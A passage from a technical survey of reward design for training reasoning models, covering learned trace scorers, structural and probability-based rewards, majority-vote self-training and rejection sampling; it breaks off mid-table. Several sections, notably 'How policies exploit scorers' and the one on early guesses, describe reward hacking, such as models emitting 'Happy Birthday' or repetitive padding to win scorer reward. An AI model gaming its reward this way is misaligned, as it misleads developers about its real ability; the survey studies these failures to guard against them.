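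This produced 103,000 training pairs in which both traces had correct answers. The thinking reward model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that outputs a single score, t. It is trained to model the probability of preferring trace a to trace b as σ(t_a − t_b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On held-out pairs, the model chose the preferred trace 88.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for an existing step scorer. But the same procedure labeled both the training and held-out pairs, so the 88.6% measures how well the model copies DeepSeek-V3.2's preferences.

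In reinforcement learning, the score affects only correct answers:

R = v × (1 − α + α × σ(t))

Here v is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2, a correct answer receives a reward between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong one receives 0 however good its trace looks. The table gives average accuracy on five science and general reasoning tests and five mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Science and general, verifier only | With thinking reward | Mathematics, verifier only | With thinking reward |
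|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9% | 31.1% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9% | 31.8% | 20.4% | 24.2% |

The gains are modest but appear in all six comparisons. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 11% more GPU time than with the verifier alone, not counting what it took to build the preference data. The researchers also report better traces, but they measured this with the same DeepSeek-V3.2 procedure that had produced the training labels, so the accuracy gains are stronger evidence that the reward is useful.

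Part of the benefit may come from groups in which every answer is correct, where an outcome reward gives no signal. But GRPO scales up small bonuses in such groups. If two of eight correct solutions earn a slightly higher bonus, the other six receive the same penalty as the wrong answers in the earlier cookie example. Misplaced bonuses could therefore do real damage on questions the model already answers correctly.

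### Does the bonus leave the goal unchanged?

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* claims that this reward does not change which policies are optimal. Its proof treats the bonus as potential-based shaping, where the potential is a partial trace's thinking score if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

The invariance theorem does not apply, because the proposed potential equals the whole bonus at the end of the trace, where the theorem requires it to be zero. The theorem also requires the potential to be a function of the state, but this one depends on whether the answer will be correct, which a partial trace does not determine.

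The claim itself is also false, because the bonus can favor a less accurate policy, just as a bonus for self-checks can. A policy that is right 90% of the time with untidy traces (σ(t) = 0.1) gets an average reward of about 0.74, while one that is right 80% of the time with neat traces (σ(t) = 0.9) gets about 0.78.

The claim also conflicts with the reward's purpose. In slides presenting the work, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that verifiers cannot rank correct traces against each other and that the thinking reward can. Two policies that always answer correctly are equally good under the verifier. If the thinking reward ranks one above the other, the lower-ranked policy is no longer optimal.

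Every correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1, which gives a weaker guarantee that the policy with the highest reward is at least 80% as accurate as the most accurate policy available.

### Rewarding the structure of a trace

Other rewards depend on how a trace is organized, not on the claims in its steps. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces TACReward, which compares the model's trace with one from a stronger teacher. DeepSeek-V3.2 labels each step with one of 20 types, such as "formulate strategy", "apply known formula" or "check validity". A program then aligns the two sequences and counts the unmatched steps.

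Suppose the teacher's trace has five steps and the policy's trace matches it except for a missing validity check. One step is unmatched, out of a worst case of 5 + 4 = 9, so the first part of the score, fitness, is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. The second part, precision, falls if the structure found in the policy's trace would allow many steps that the teacher did not take. Here precision is 1. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.94. A trace that copied all five types of step would score 1 even if it contained an arithmetic error, such as dividing 96 by 16 and getting 8.

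Structure may still help indicate whether a solution is correct. When Lee and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, correct solutions from four other models matched its structure better on average than wrong ones did. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 240 steps with several algorithms, including RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other rollouts as its baseline, and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that treats each response as a single unit. The table gives averages over five tests, recalculated from the individual scores.

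| Algorithm | Without TACReward | With TACReward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| GRPO | 19.9% | 22.5% |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 30.7% |

The headline gain of 89% from adding TACReward to GSPO is too high because it compares an average over seven tests (32.5%) with an average over five for GSPO alone. On the same five tests, the gain is 79%, and more than half of it comes from KSAT 2025, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 53.3%. GSPO alone also did worse than the untrained model, which averaged 19.4%. The smaller gains with GRPO and RLOO are probably a better guide to how much TACReward helps.

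TACReward does not need a human-written trace for each question. However, the training of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, began with traces that people had helped rewrite, so some human influence may still reach the policy.

SARL, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, uses neither a teacher nor the correct answer. It splits a trace into steps, groups steps with similar meanings into types, and draws a link between two types whenever one directly follows the other. The reward is

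R = C / 2 + 1 / (1 + L)

C is the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two types that both link to a third also link to each other. L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two types. The formula favors "small-world" networks, which have tight local clusters and short paths between them. The idea comes partly from studies of connections in the human brain.

A trace that goes through three types of step once each forms a chain, with C = 0 and L = 4/3, and earns about 0.43. If it returns to the first type at the end, the chain becomes a triangle, with C = 1 and L = 1, and the reward rises to the maximum of 1. The formula doesn't depend on the question, so a model could earn the full reward by cycling through three kinds of irrelevant remark.

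Accuracy still rose when Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for the structure of its reasoning, training it with GRPO on old AIME problems. Its average on four mathematics tests went from 64.5% to 72.2%, compared with 71.7% when they rewarded correct answers instead. The half-point difference is too small to show that structure is the better reward, but it is striking that a reward using no answer labels did about as well as the verifier. However, Qwen3-4B was already a strong reasoning model, and other Qwen models have improved with format rewards and even random ones. The mathematics comparison included no random reward, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the structure of the reasoning.

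### Proofs graded by a trained verifier

A mathematical proof often has no final answer for a program to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model, the verifier, to grade proofs written in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs for them, and had mathematicians score a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score s′. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' score, provided it follows the required format.

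With this reward, the verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while reporting problems that don't exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. These quality figures come from the meta-verifier itself, so they are not independent evidence of the improvement.

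The proof-writing model must also grade its own work, because without such training it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of self-assessment)

The second term is high if the model's own score is close to the verifier's and the problems it reports are real. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model presents it as perfect and 0.24 if the model correctly identifies the flaws. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model gains much more by fixing errors than by admitting them.

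As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. At first, people labeled new proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. Later, a program generated many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier voted on whether each reported problem was real. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a real problem. In the last two training rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely.

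This reinforcement learning needed no human-written proofs as targets, so the system fits the definition of training without human-annotated traces. It still needed experts to judge both proofs and criticisms of proofs.

Experts who graded the final model's proofs found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. These results also depended on a large search, in which the model started with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results show that the verifier is a useful guide, but not how much of the improvement came from training on its scores.

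### How policies exploit scorers

DeepSeek ran into reward hacking with a reward model that scored how helpful a response was. A graph in the supplementary information of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows the reward rising over several hundred steps while accuracy on Codeforces programming problems fell. The policy had learned to score higher at the expense of its reasoning. Because the reward model was not designed to assess traces, the case is a warning about learned rewards in general, not a direct test of trace scorers.

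The risk of reward hacking is also why DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without learned rewards, and the supplementary information gives more objections to step scorers. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether one is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, while human labels are difficult to collect at scale. Retraining the scorer to keep up with the policy takes more computation and complicates the training system. DeepSeek does consider a language model reliable for the narrower job of checking a short answer against a known correct one.

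A scorer learns from a limited set of traces. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that training the policy moves it steadily further from those traces. The scorer then has to extrapolate, and small changes in wording can shift its scores considerably. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs the scorer overrates.

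How an algorithm combines step scores can make this much worse. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a step scorer on PRM800K, a dataset of steps that people had marked right or wrong. They then compared two ways of crediting each step, using either the sum of all later scores or the lowest one. The table shows both methods on a failed cookie trace with invented scores.

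| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Lowest from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll count the cookies, then divide" | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| 8 dozen | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 96 cookies | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 96 ÷ 16 = 8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Summing the scores reinforces the opening plan and penalizes the attempt to carry it out. It also rewards padding, as summing Math-Shepherd's scores does. In the experiments, a model trained on summed scores learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

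When the total is the minimum of the step scores, each extra reasoning step can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Cheng and colleagues approximate this by giving low scores most of the weight. Training then stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the model reached an average of 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% for training on correct answers.

Taking the minimum still leaves an incentive to avoid solving the problem. A trace containing only the plan would receive +0.8, more than a full solution whose weakest step scored +0.5. Without a verifier, reward hacking returned at training step 270. The model began to output "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the scorer gave these responses high scores. The researchers attribute this to the scorer processing text from left to right, which leaves it unable to detect that no solution will follow.

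Checking answers against references for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Nearly all of the lead over training on correct answers alone came from one small contest, AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four tests, accuracy averaged about 46%, compared with about 45% for training on correct answers alone. The improvement in stability is therefore more convincing than the improvement in accuracy.

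Even with a verifier, doubling the weight of the step scores led training to collapse at step 365, over only five updates. The model had begun producing long, repetitive responses that still ended in the correct answer, so the verifier accepted them, and the scorer's training data contained no such repetition.

### Gating, retraining and checking the checker

Developers can measure reward hacking by logging a trusted check next to the learned reward. *SeekJudge* (2026) did this for models that operate computer programs. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose faster under the learned judges than under a rule-based check. The difference was 25.0 percentage points for one judge, but only 4.2 and 2.9 for two others. The judge with the smallest difference accepted fewer attempts than the rule-based check throughout training. Such a strict judge may be harder to fool, but it can also reject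 good work.

Gating a bonus on a correct answer, as the thinking reward model does, limits the damage from a bad scorer, since a response that only thanks the user would get no bonus. The policy can still exploit the scorer when its answers are correct, for example by writing in a style that DeepSeek-V3.2 happens to prefer, or by leaving out anything the scorer might penalize. Gating also requires a verifier, so it can't be used for open-ended questions, where a learned reward would be most useful.

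PRIME deals with the policy's drift by retraining its scorer on the policy's latest rollouts. Cui and colleagues found that a scorer that began as a copy of the starting model and kept learning did better than one they had trained beforehand on extra rollouts and then left fixed. PRIME's approach partly answers DeepSeek's objection about the resources needed for retraining, because the verifier has already labeled the latest rollouts for training the policy. But the labels don't reflect errors that the verifier misses, so the scorer could learn to reward the nonsense cookie solution that happens to reach the right answer.

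The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 has no reference answer to check against, so the policy could learn to fool both it and the verifier. Shao and colleagues argue that the meta-verifier should be more reliable than the verifier, because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Experts graded the final proofs independently of both models, and their grades support this argument. On problems it did not fully solve, the system also usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs, which would be unlikely if it had mainly learned to hide errors from its verifier.

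## Rewards from the model's own probabilities

When no program can check an answer, a developer can score a reasoning trace with the probabilities the model assigns to text. For example, the reference answer to a medical question might be a whole sentence, and an exact-match check would reject a correct response that used different words. Some methods reward a trace for making the reference answer more probable. Others use no reference answer and reward the model for being confident, or for reaching the same answer in most of its attempts.

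These rewards measure how likely the model is to give an answer, whereas a verifier checks whether the answer is correct. When the reward uses a reference answer, all the information about correctness comes from whoever supplied that answer. Without a reference answer, a wrong answer that the model often gives can receive the full reward.

### Deriving the reward

A model can reach the same answer through many traces. The probability that it gives the reference answer y* to a question x is therefore a sum over every possible trace z:

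π(y* | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) × π(y* | x, z)

The first factor is the chance that the model writes the trace, and the second is the chance that it then gives the reference answer. The gradient of the sum has two parts:

∇π(y* | x) = E[ π(y* | x, z) × ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇π(y* | x, z) ]

E is the average over traces sampled from the model. The first part is the ordinary policy gradient with π(y* | x, z) as the reward, so it reinforces traces that make the reference answer probable. The second part trains the model to give the reference answer after its own trace. Neither part needs a human-written trace.

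Suppose the model gives the reference answer with probability 0.1 when it writes no trace. Trace A raises this to 0.4 and trace B to 0.15. The methods below score the two traces in different ways:

| Score | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Gain over no trace | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Gain in log probability | +1.39 | +0.41 |
| Log probability relative to the average of the two traces | +0.37 | −0.61 |
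| GRPO advantage in a group of two | +1 | −1 |

Trace B helped, but GRPO makes it less probable because trace A helped more.

If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the average outcome reward. After trace A, a sampled answer would pass an exact-match check 40% of the time, so using 0.4 as the reward gives the same average update with less noise. But when the answer is long, the probability of its exact wording is tiny even after excellent reasoning, and much of the research on these rewards addresses this problem.

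### From web text to reference answers

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained a model on ordinary web text, using the next few words of each page as the reference answer. After every token, the model writes several short hidden thoughts. The reward for a thought is

log p(following words | text, thought) − log(average of this probability over the thoughts)

Trace A would get a reward of +0.37 and trace B −0.61. The researchers dropped negative rewards because training was more stable without them, so only trace A would have an effect. They also added a small network that sets how much a thought changes the prediction, since the model's thoughts tend to make its predictions worse early in training.

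Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations. The model was not trained on either dataset. Thoughts helped most with words that were hard to predict. The GSM8K score is still very low, but the reward came from unlabeled text, which is almost unlimited.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, used questions with reference answers. Their program removes the answer the model wrote, inserts the reference answer and reads off the probability of each of its tokens. The reward is

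(mean token probability after the trace) − (mean token probability with no trace)

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. They chose the mean because multiplying the probabilities makes the reward too sensitive to wording. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, but moves the mean only from 0.537 to 0.550. Replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

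The no-trace score is the same for every rollout of a question, so it cancels in GRPO. Clipping sets the reward to 0 for every trace that lowers the probability, so if all the traces in a group lower it, the model learns nothing from them. Without clipping, GRPO would reinforce the least harmful one. Yu and colleagues also skip questions whose rewards vary little between rollouts.

They trained on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and averaged accuracy over seven tests:

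| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based verifier | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 52.6% | 53.6% |

The rule-based verifier was probably a weak baseline here. People labeled responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions as right or wrong. On the mathematics questions, the verifier scored 0.95 at separating right from wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the general questions it scored only 0.61, mainly because it rejected correct answers with unfamiliar wording. The probability reward did considerably better on the general questions. In training on mathematics data, adding the probability reward to the verifier raised accuracy on TheoremQA by 4.0 points but lowered it on Minerva by 1.0 point.

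### Easy and hard tokens

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, argue that a reward based on the mean token probability can favor traces that help only with easy tokens. Suppose that, without a trace, the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.05. A filler trace raises both easy tokens to 0.99 and leaves the hard one unchanged, while a useful trace raises only the hard token, to 0.20. The filler trace gets the higher mean, 0.677 compared with 0.667.

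| How the reward combines the tokens | Gain from filler | Gain from useful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Geometric mean | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Weighted sum | +0.02 | +0.45 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three probabilities, so one very improbable token lowers it sharply. The weighted sum multiplies each probability by −log of the token's probability without a trace, which here gives the hard token 28 times the weight of an easy one. Whichever formula they use, Wang and colleagues subtract the no-trace score, set negative results to zero and standardize within the group as GRPO does. They also keep the second part of the gradient, which trains the model to give the reference answer after its trace.

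They trained three base models on 200,000 question-answer pairs from a general instruction dataset. The table gives averages recalculated from the nine test scores. The paper's own averages for the two Llama models are about two points higher, but the methods rank in the same order.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning on answers | Mean (RLPR) | Geometric mean | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 35.4% | 38.2% |
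| Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 48.8% | 53.0% | 54.5% |

The largest gains were in mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% on GSM8K with the weighted sum, 65.0% with the mean and 29.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone.

With the mean, the traces of both Llama models soon became short and repetitive, as expected from the filler example. This collapse may not be a general property of the mean, because Yu and colleagues did not see it with Qwen2.5-3B, and Wang and colleagues used their own version of RLPR with different models and data. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because an unusual synonym in the reference answer can dominate it. Yu and colleagues gave this as their reason for avoiding products.

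### Comparing steps with a self-written trace

A reward based only on the answer does not compare the steps of a trace with anything. In 2026, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S* (short for Probabilistic Process Supervision), had the model write its own reference trace. The model sees the question together with the reference answer and writes several traces, and the program keeps the one that makes the answer most probable. The program then cuts each ordinary rollout into equal steps. For each step, it calculates

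log π(rest of reference trace | question, steps so far) − log π(rest of reference trace | question, masked steps)

The "rest" can begin at any point in the reference trace, and the reward is the largest value over all starting points. The reward is high if the steps so far make some remaining part of the reference trace easier to predict. For the last step, the reward is instead the log probability of the reference answer.

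The method averages the step rewards into one number for the rollout, weighting the first step about three quarters as much as a late one. Every token in the rollout therefore still gets the same advantage, so despite its name, the method doesn't pick out the good steps within a trace. The program uses this number only if every rollout in the group fails, to rank failed traces in groups that would otherwise provide no signal. If any rollout succeeds, the program uses the outcome reward instead. Badly formatted rollouts always get −1.

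Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, and on open-ended medical questions. Three language models judged the answers, and the table shows the average of their verdicts.

| Training | DROP | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 21.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with a word-overlap reward | 68.4% | 22.4% |
| RLPR | 67.6% | 22.9% |
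| P2S | 70.7% | 24.3% |

The medical gain is small and may be partly due to chance. On DROP, choosing the reference trace at random lowered accuracy to 66.2%, below the 68.4% reached without step rewards, so using a poor reference trace can be worse than using none.

### A guess stated early

A trace might contain only the sentence "The answer is 6." Models tend to repeat what they have just written, so if the guess is right, the probability of the reference answer might jump from 0.1 to 0.95. This trace would then earn far more than trace A, despite containing no reasoning. RLPR removes the final answer before scoring but leaves any copy of it in the trace.

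Whether guessing pays on average depends on the formula. Suppose the model guesses right 10% of the time, and a wrong guess lowers the probability of the reference answer to 0.005. Compare a policy that always guesses with one that always writes trace B, which reliably raises the probability to 0.15:

| Reward | Average for guessing | Average for trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.10 | 0.15 |
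| Gain over no trace, with negative gains set to zero | 0.085 | 0.05 |
| Gain in log probability | −2.5 | +0.41 |

With the plain probability, guessing earns no more than writing no trace. Clipping removes the penalty for wrong guesses, so guessing earns more than trace B even though the model is less accurate. RLPR and native reasoning training both clip this way. The log probability penalizes wrong guesses heavily, but only if the developer keeps the negative rewards, which Quiet-STaR drops. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a reward based on log probability did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on two of the three models.

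Subtracting the no-trace score helps on easy questions. If the model already gives the right answer 90% of the time, stating it early can raise the reward by at most 0.1. Long reference answers also limit the gain somewhat, because stating the number 6 does little to make a full explanation more probable.

P2S offers limited protection against rewarding guesses. Its reward uses the best-matching part of a reference trace, so a guess may earn reward by predicting only the last line. More importantly, if a guess is correct, P2S applies the outcome reward to its group, which gives the guess full credit.

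Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, measure where in a trace the gain occurs. Each token's gain is the rise in the log probability of the reference answer. If a careful trace raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9, the gains for its steps are +1.10, +0.69 and +0.41. A lucky guess that goes straight from 0.1 to 0.9 has a gain of +2.20 at one token. A developer could spot the guess from this pattern, but both traces have the same total gain, so a reward based on the total can't distinguish them, and neither can a verifier that checks only the answer.

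### Confidence and agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed the reference answer as well. Their method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform:

self-certainty = average over the response's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, p is the model's distribution, and KL measures how much U and p differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if all four are equally likely, 0.43 if one has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The formula does not use the correct answer.

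*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which instead rewards agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers each test question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. A rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the test questions themselves but never sees the correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues compared both kinds of reward with correct labels, training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems:

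| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Correct answer | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Random rewards have also improved some Qwen models, but Zhao and colleagues found that they made training collapse in this set-up.

Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Random rewards had also raised this model's MATH-500 score considerably, so the results for Llama-3.1-8B are more informative. Llama's score rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. The trained Qwen model's average accuracy on a single attempt was also higher than the original model's majority-vote accuracy, so training did more than make the model give its original majority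 answers more often.

On AIME, majority voting initially found the right label for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong label a "lucky hit". When the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the wrong label, so they correctly receive a reward of 0.

That 92% overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose 10 of 64 rollouts agree on a wrong answer, 3 are right, and the other 51 give scattered wrong answers. The rewards are correct for those 51, or 80% of the group. But GRPO gives the 10 rollouts that agree an advantage of +2.32 and the 3 correct ones −0.43, so training reinforces only wrong traces on that question.

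### How agreement becomes confident error

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a KL penalty of strength β, fully optimizing the majority-voting reward for one round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the answer starts with a 40% share, its share rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds. Real updates move only part of the way each round, but in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, training makes the model increasingly certain of it, whether or not it is correct.

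In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training on majority votes at first kept up with training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tuned five rewards based on confidence or agreement. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. With self-certainty and majority voting, performance declined gradually. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

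When Zhao and colleagues calculated self-certainty with a fixed copy of the starting model, the policy began adding an already-solved problem to the end of its answers after about 100 updates. This raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Calculating the score with the current model prevented this in their runs, but longer experiments by He and colleagues suggest that it only delays the decline.

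Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. The model improved on other tests even after training on 32 questions for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few questions changes the model only locally. The improvement must have come from something other than correct labels, perhaps better formatting or more decisive answers, but the experiment did not include random labels for comparison.

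### Attempts to prevent collapse

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, take the labels from somewhere other than the rollouts that training rewards. One version asks each question in two wordings, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. A second version takes the vote from a teacher whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the model's own, so a sudden bad habit does not immediately affect the labels. A third combines the two. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems:

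| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Two wordings | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

Training was more stable, and accuracy improved on three of the four tests. On AIME, the hardest, all three versions did slightly worse than an ordinary vote. Rewording a question helps if the mistake depends on the original wording. If the model treats a dozen as ten, it will answer 5 cookies per person however the question is phrased, and a slow teacher will make the same mistake.

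Other methods use the vote more cautiously. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reinforces an answer only if agreement is strong, and also labels some answers as wrong so that the model can rule them out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards every answer except the most common one, including correct answers that came second.

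A majority vote can be wrong because the program drew too few samples, or because the model's most common answer would be wrong however many it drew. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem with a method that makes smaller updates when the vote is sensitive to sampling. The method matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It cannot correct the second problem, the model's own bias, which the paper shows is generally impossible to detect without outside information.

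*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such information by checking answers with an external tool, which can overturn a popular mistake. For example, a calculator can be used to catch an arithmetic error such as 96 ÷ 16 = 8, but not a false belief such as that a dozen is ten.

He and colleagues tried having the model check its own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes a search to find but only simple arithmetic to check. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the checks, but then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. How well the method worked depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B improved with both checking prompts tested, but its base version improved with only one.

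## Comparison with rejection sampling

A developer can also use a verifier to select traces instead of rewarding them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the traces that pass, is simpler than GRPO because the training step is ordinary fine-tuning. A refined version scored within a fraction of a percentage point of GRPO in one large comparison, but a basic version hardly improved on the untrained model in another. The two versions differed most obviously in how often they drew new samples.

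### Four versions of the method

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), described an early version with five steps:

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt and have the model attempt every training question once.
2. Keep the traces that reach the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new trace. If the trace reaches that answer, keep it and delete the hint.
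4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on all the kept traces.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hints in step 3, the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails, and it would stop improving once it couldn't solve any new ones. Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% after STaR without hints and 72.5% after STaR with them. On GSM8K, the hints added usable traces for only 0.5% of the training questions, and accuracy was 10.7% with them and 10.1% without.

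A model given the answer as a hint can write a trace that reaches it without justifying it. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled several varied attempts per question instead of using hints, because in early experiments hints produced many more traces with a correct answer and wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had found the reverse: when they replaced hints with more varied sampling, more bad traces reached the right answer, and the resulting models were worse. The two teams used very different models, so the better choice may depend on how well the model can already reason.

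Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned a model on GSM8K's human solutions and had it write 100 solutions to each training question. A program removed solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, then kept one for each distinct list of equations. The researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on these solutions together with the human ones, so this version still relies on human-written reasoning.

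LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% with the human solutions alone to 41.7%, but LLaMA-33B did not improve. On average, LLaMA-33B got 89 of its 100 attempts at each question right, but these contained only 2.8 distinct solutions, compared with 5.3 for LLaMA-7B. Pooling solutions from several models raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. Keeping all duplicates made little difference, so the variety of the solutions seems to matter more than their number.

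ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, repeats the process over several rounds. In each round, the model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem, and a program keeps at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems do not dominate the training data. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on these solutions and uses the fine-tuned model to generate the next round. Google's large PaLM 2-L model reached 41.9% on the MATH problems after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On programming problems, a second round lowered accuracy, probably because the model overfit the training set of only 2,342 problems.

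Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) designed *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning) to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. The current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, a learned reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the top response to each prompt. Versions for mathematics usually keep all the correct responses, because a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 gives them all the same score.

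| Method | Attempts per question | What it keeps | Model it fine-tunes | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | Correct traces | Original | Until accuracy levels off |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 100 | One correct trace per list of equations, plus human solutions | Original | 1 |
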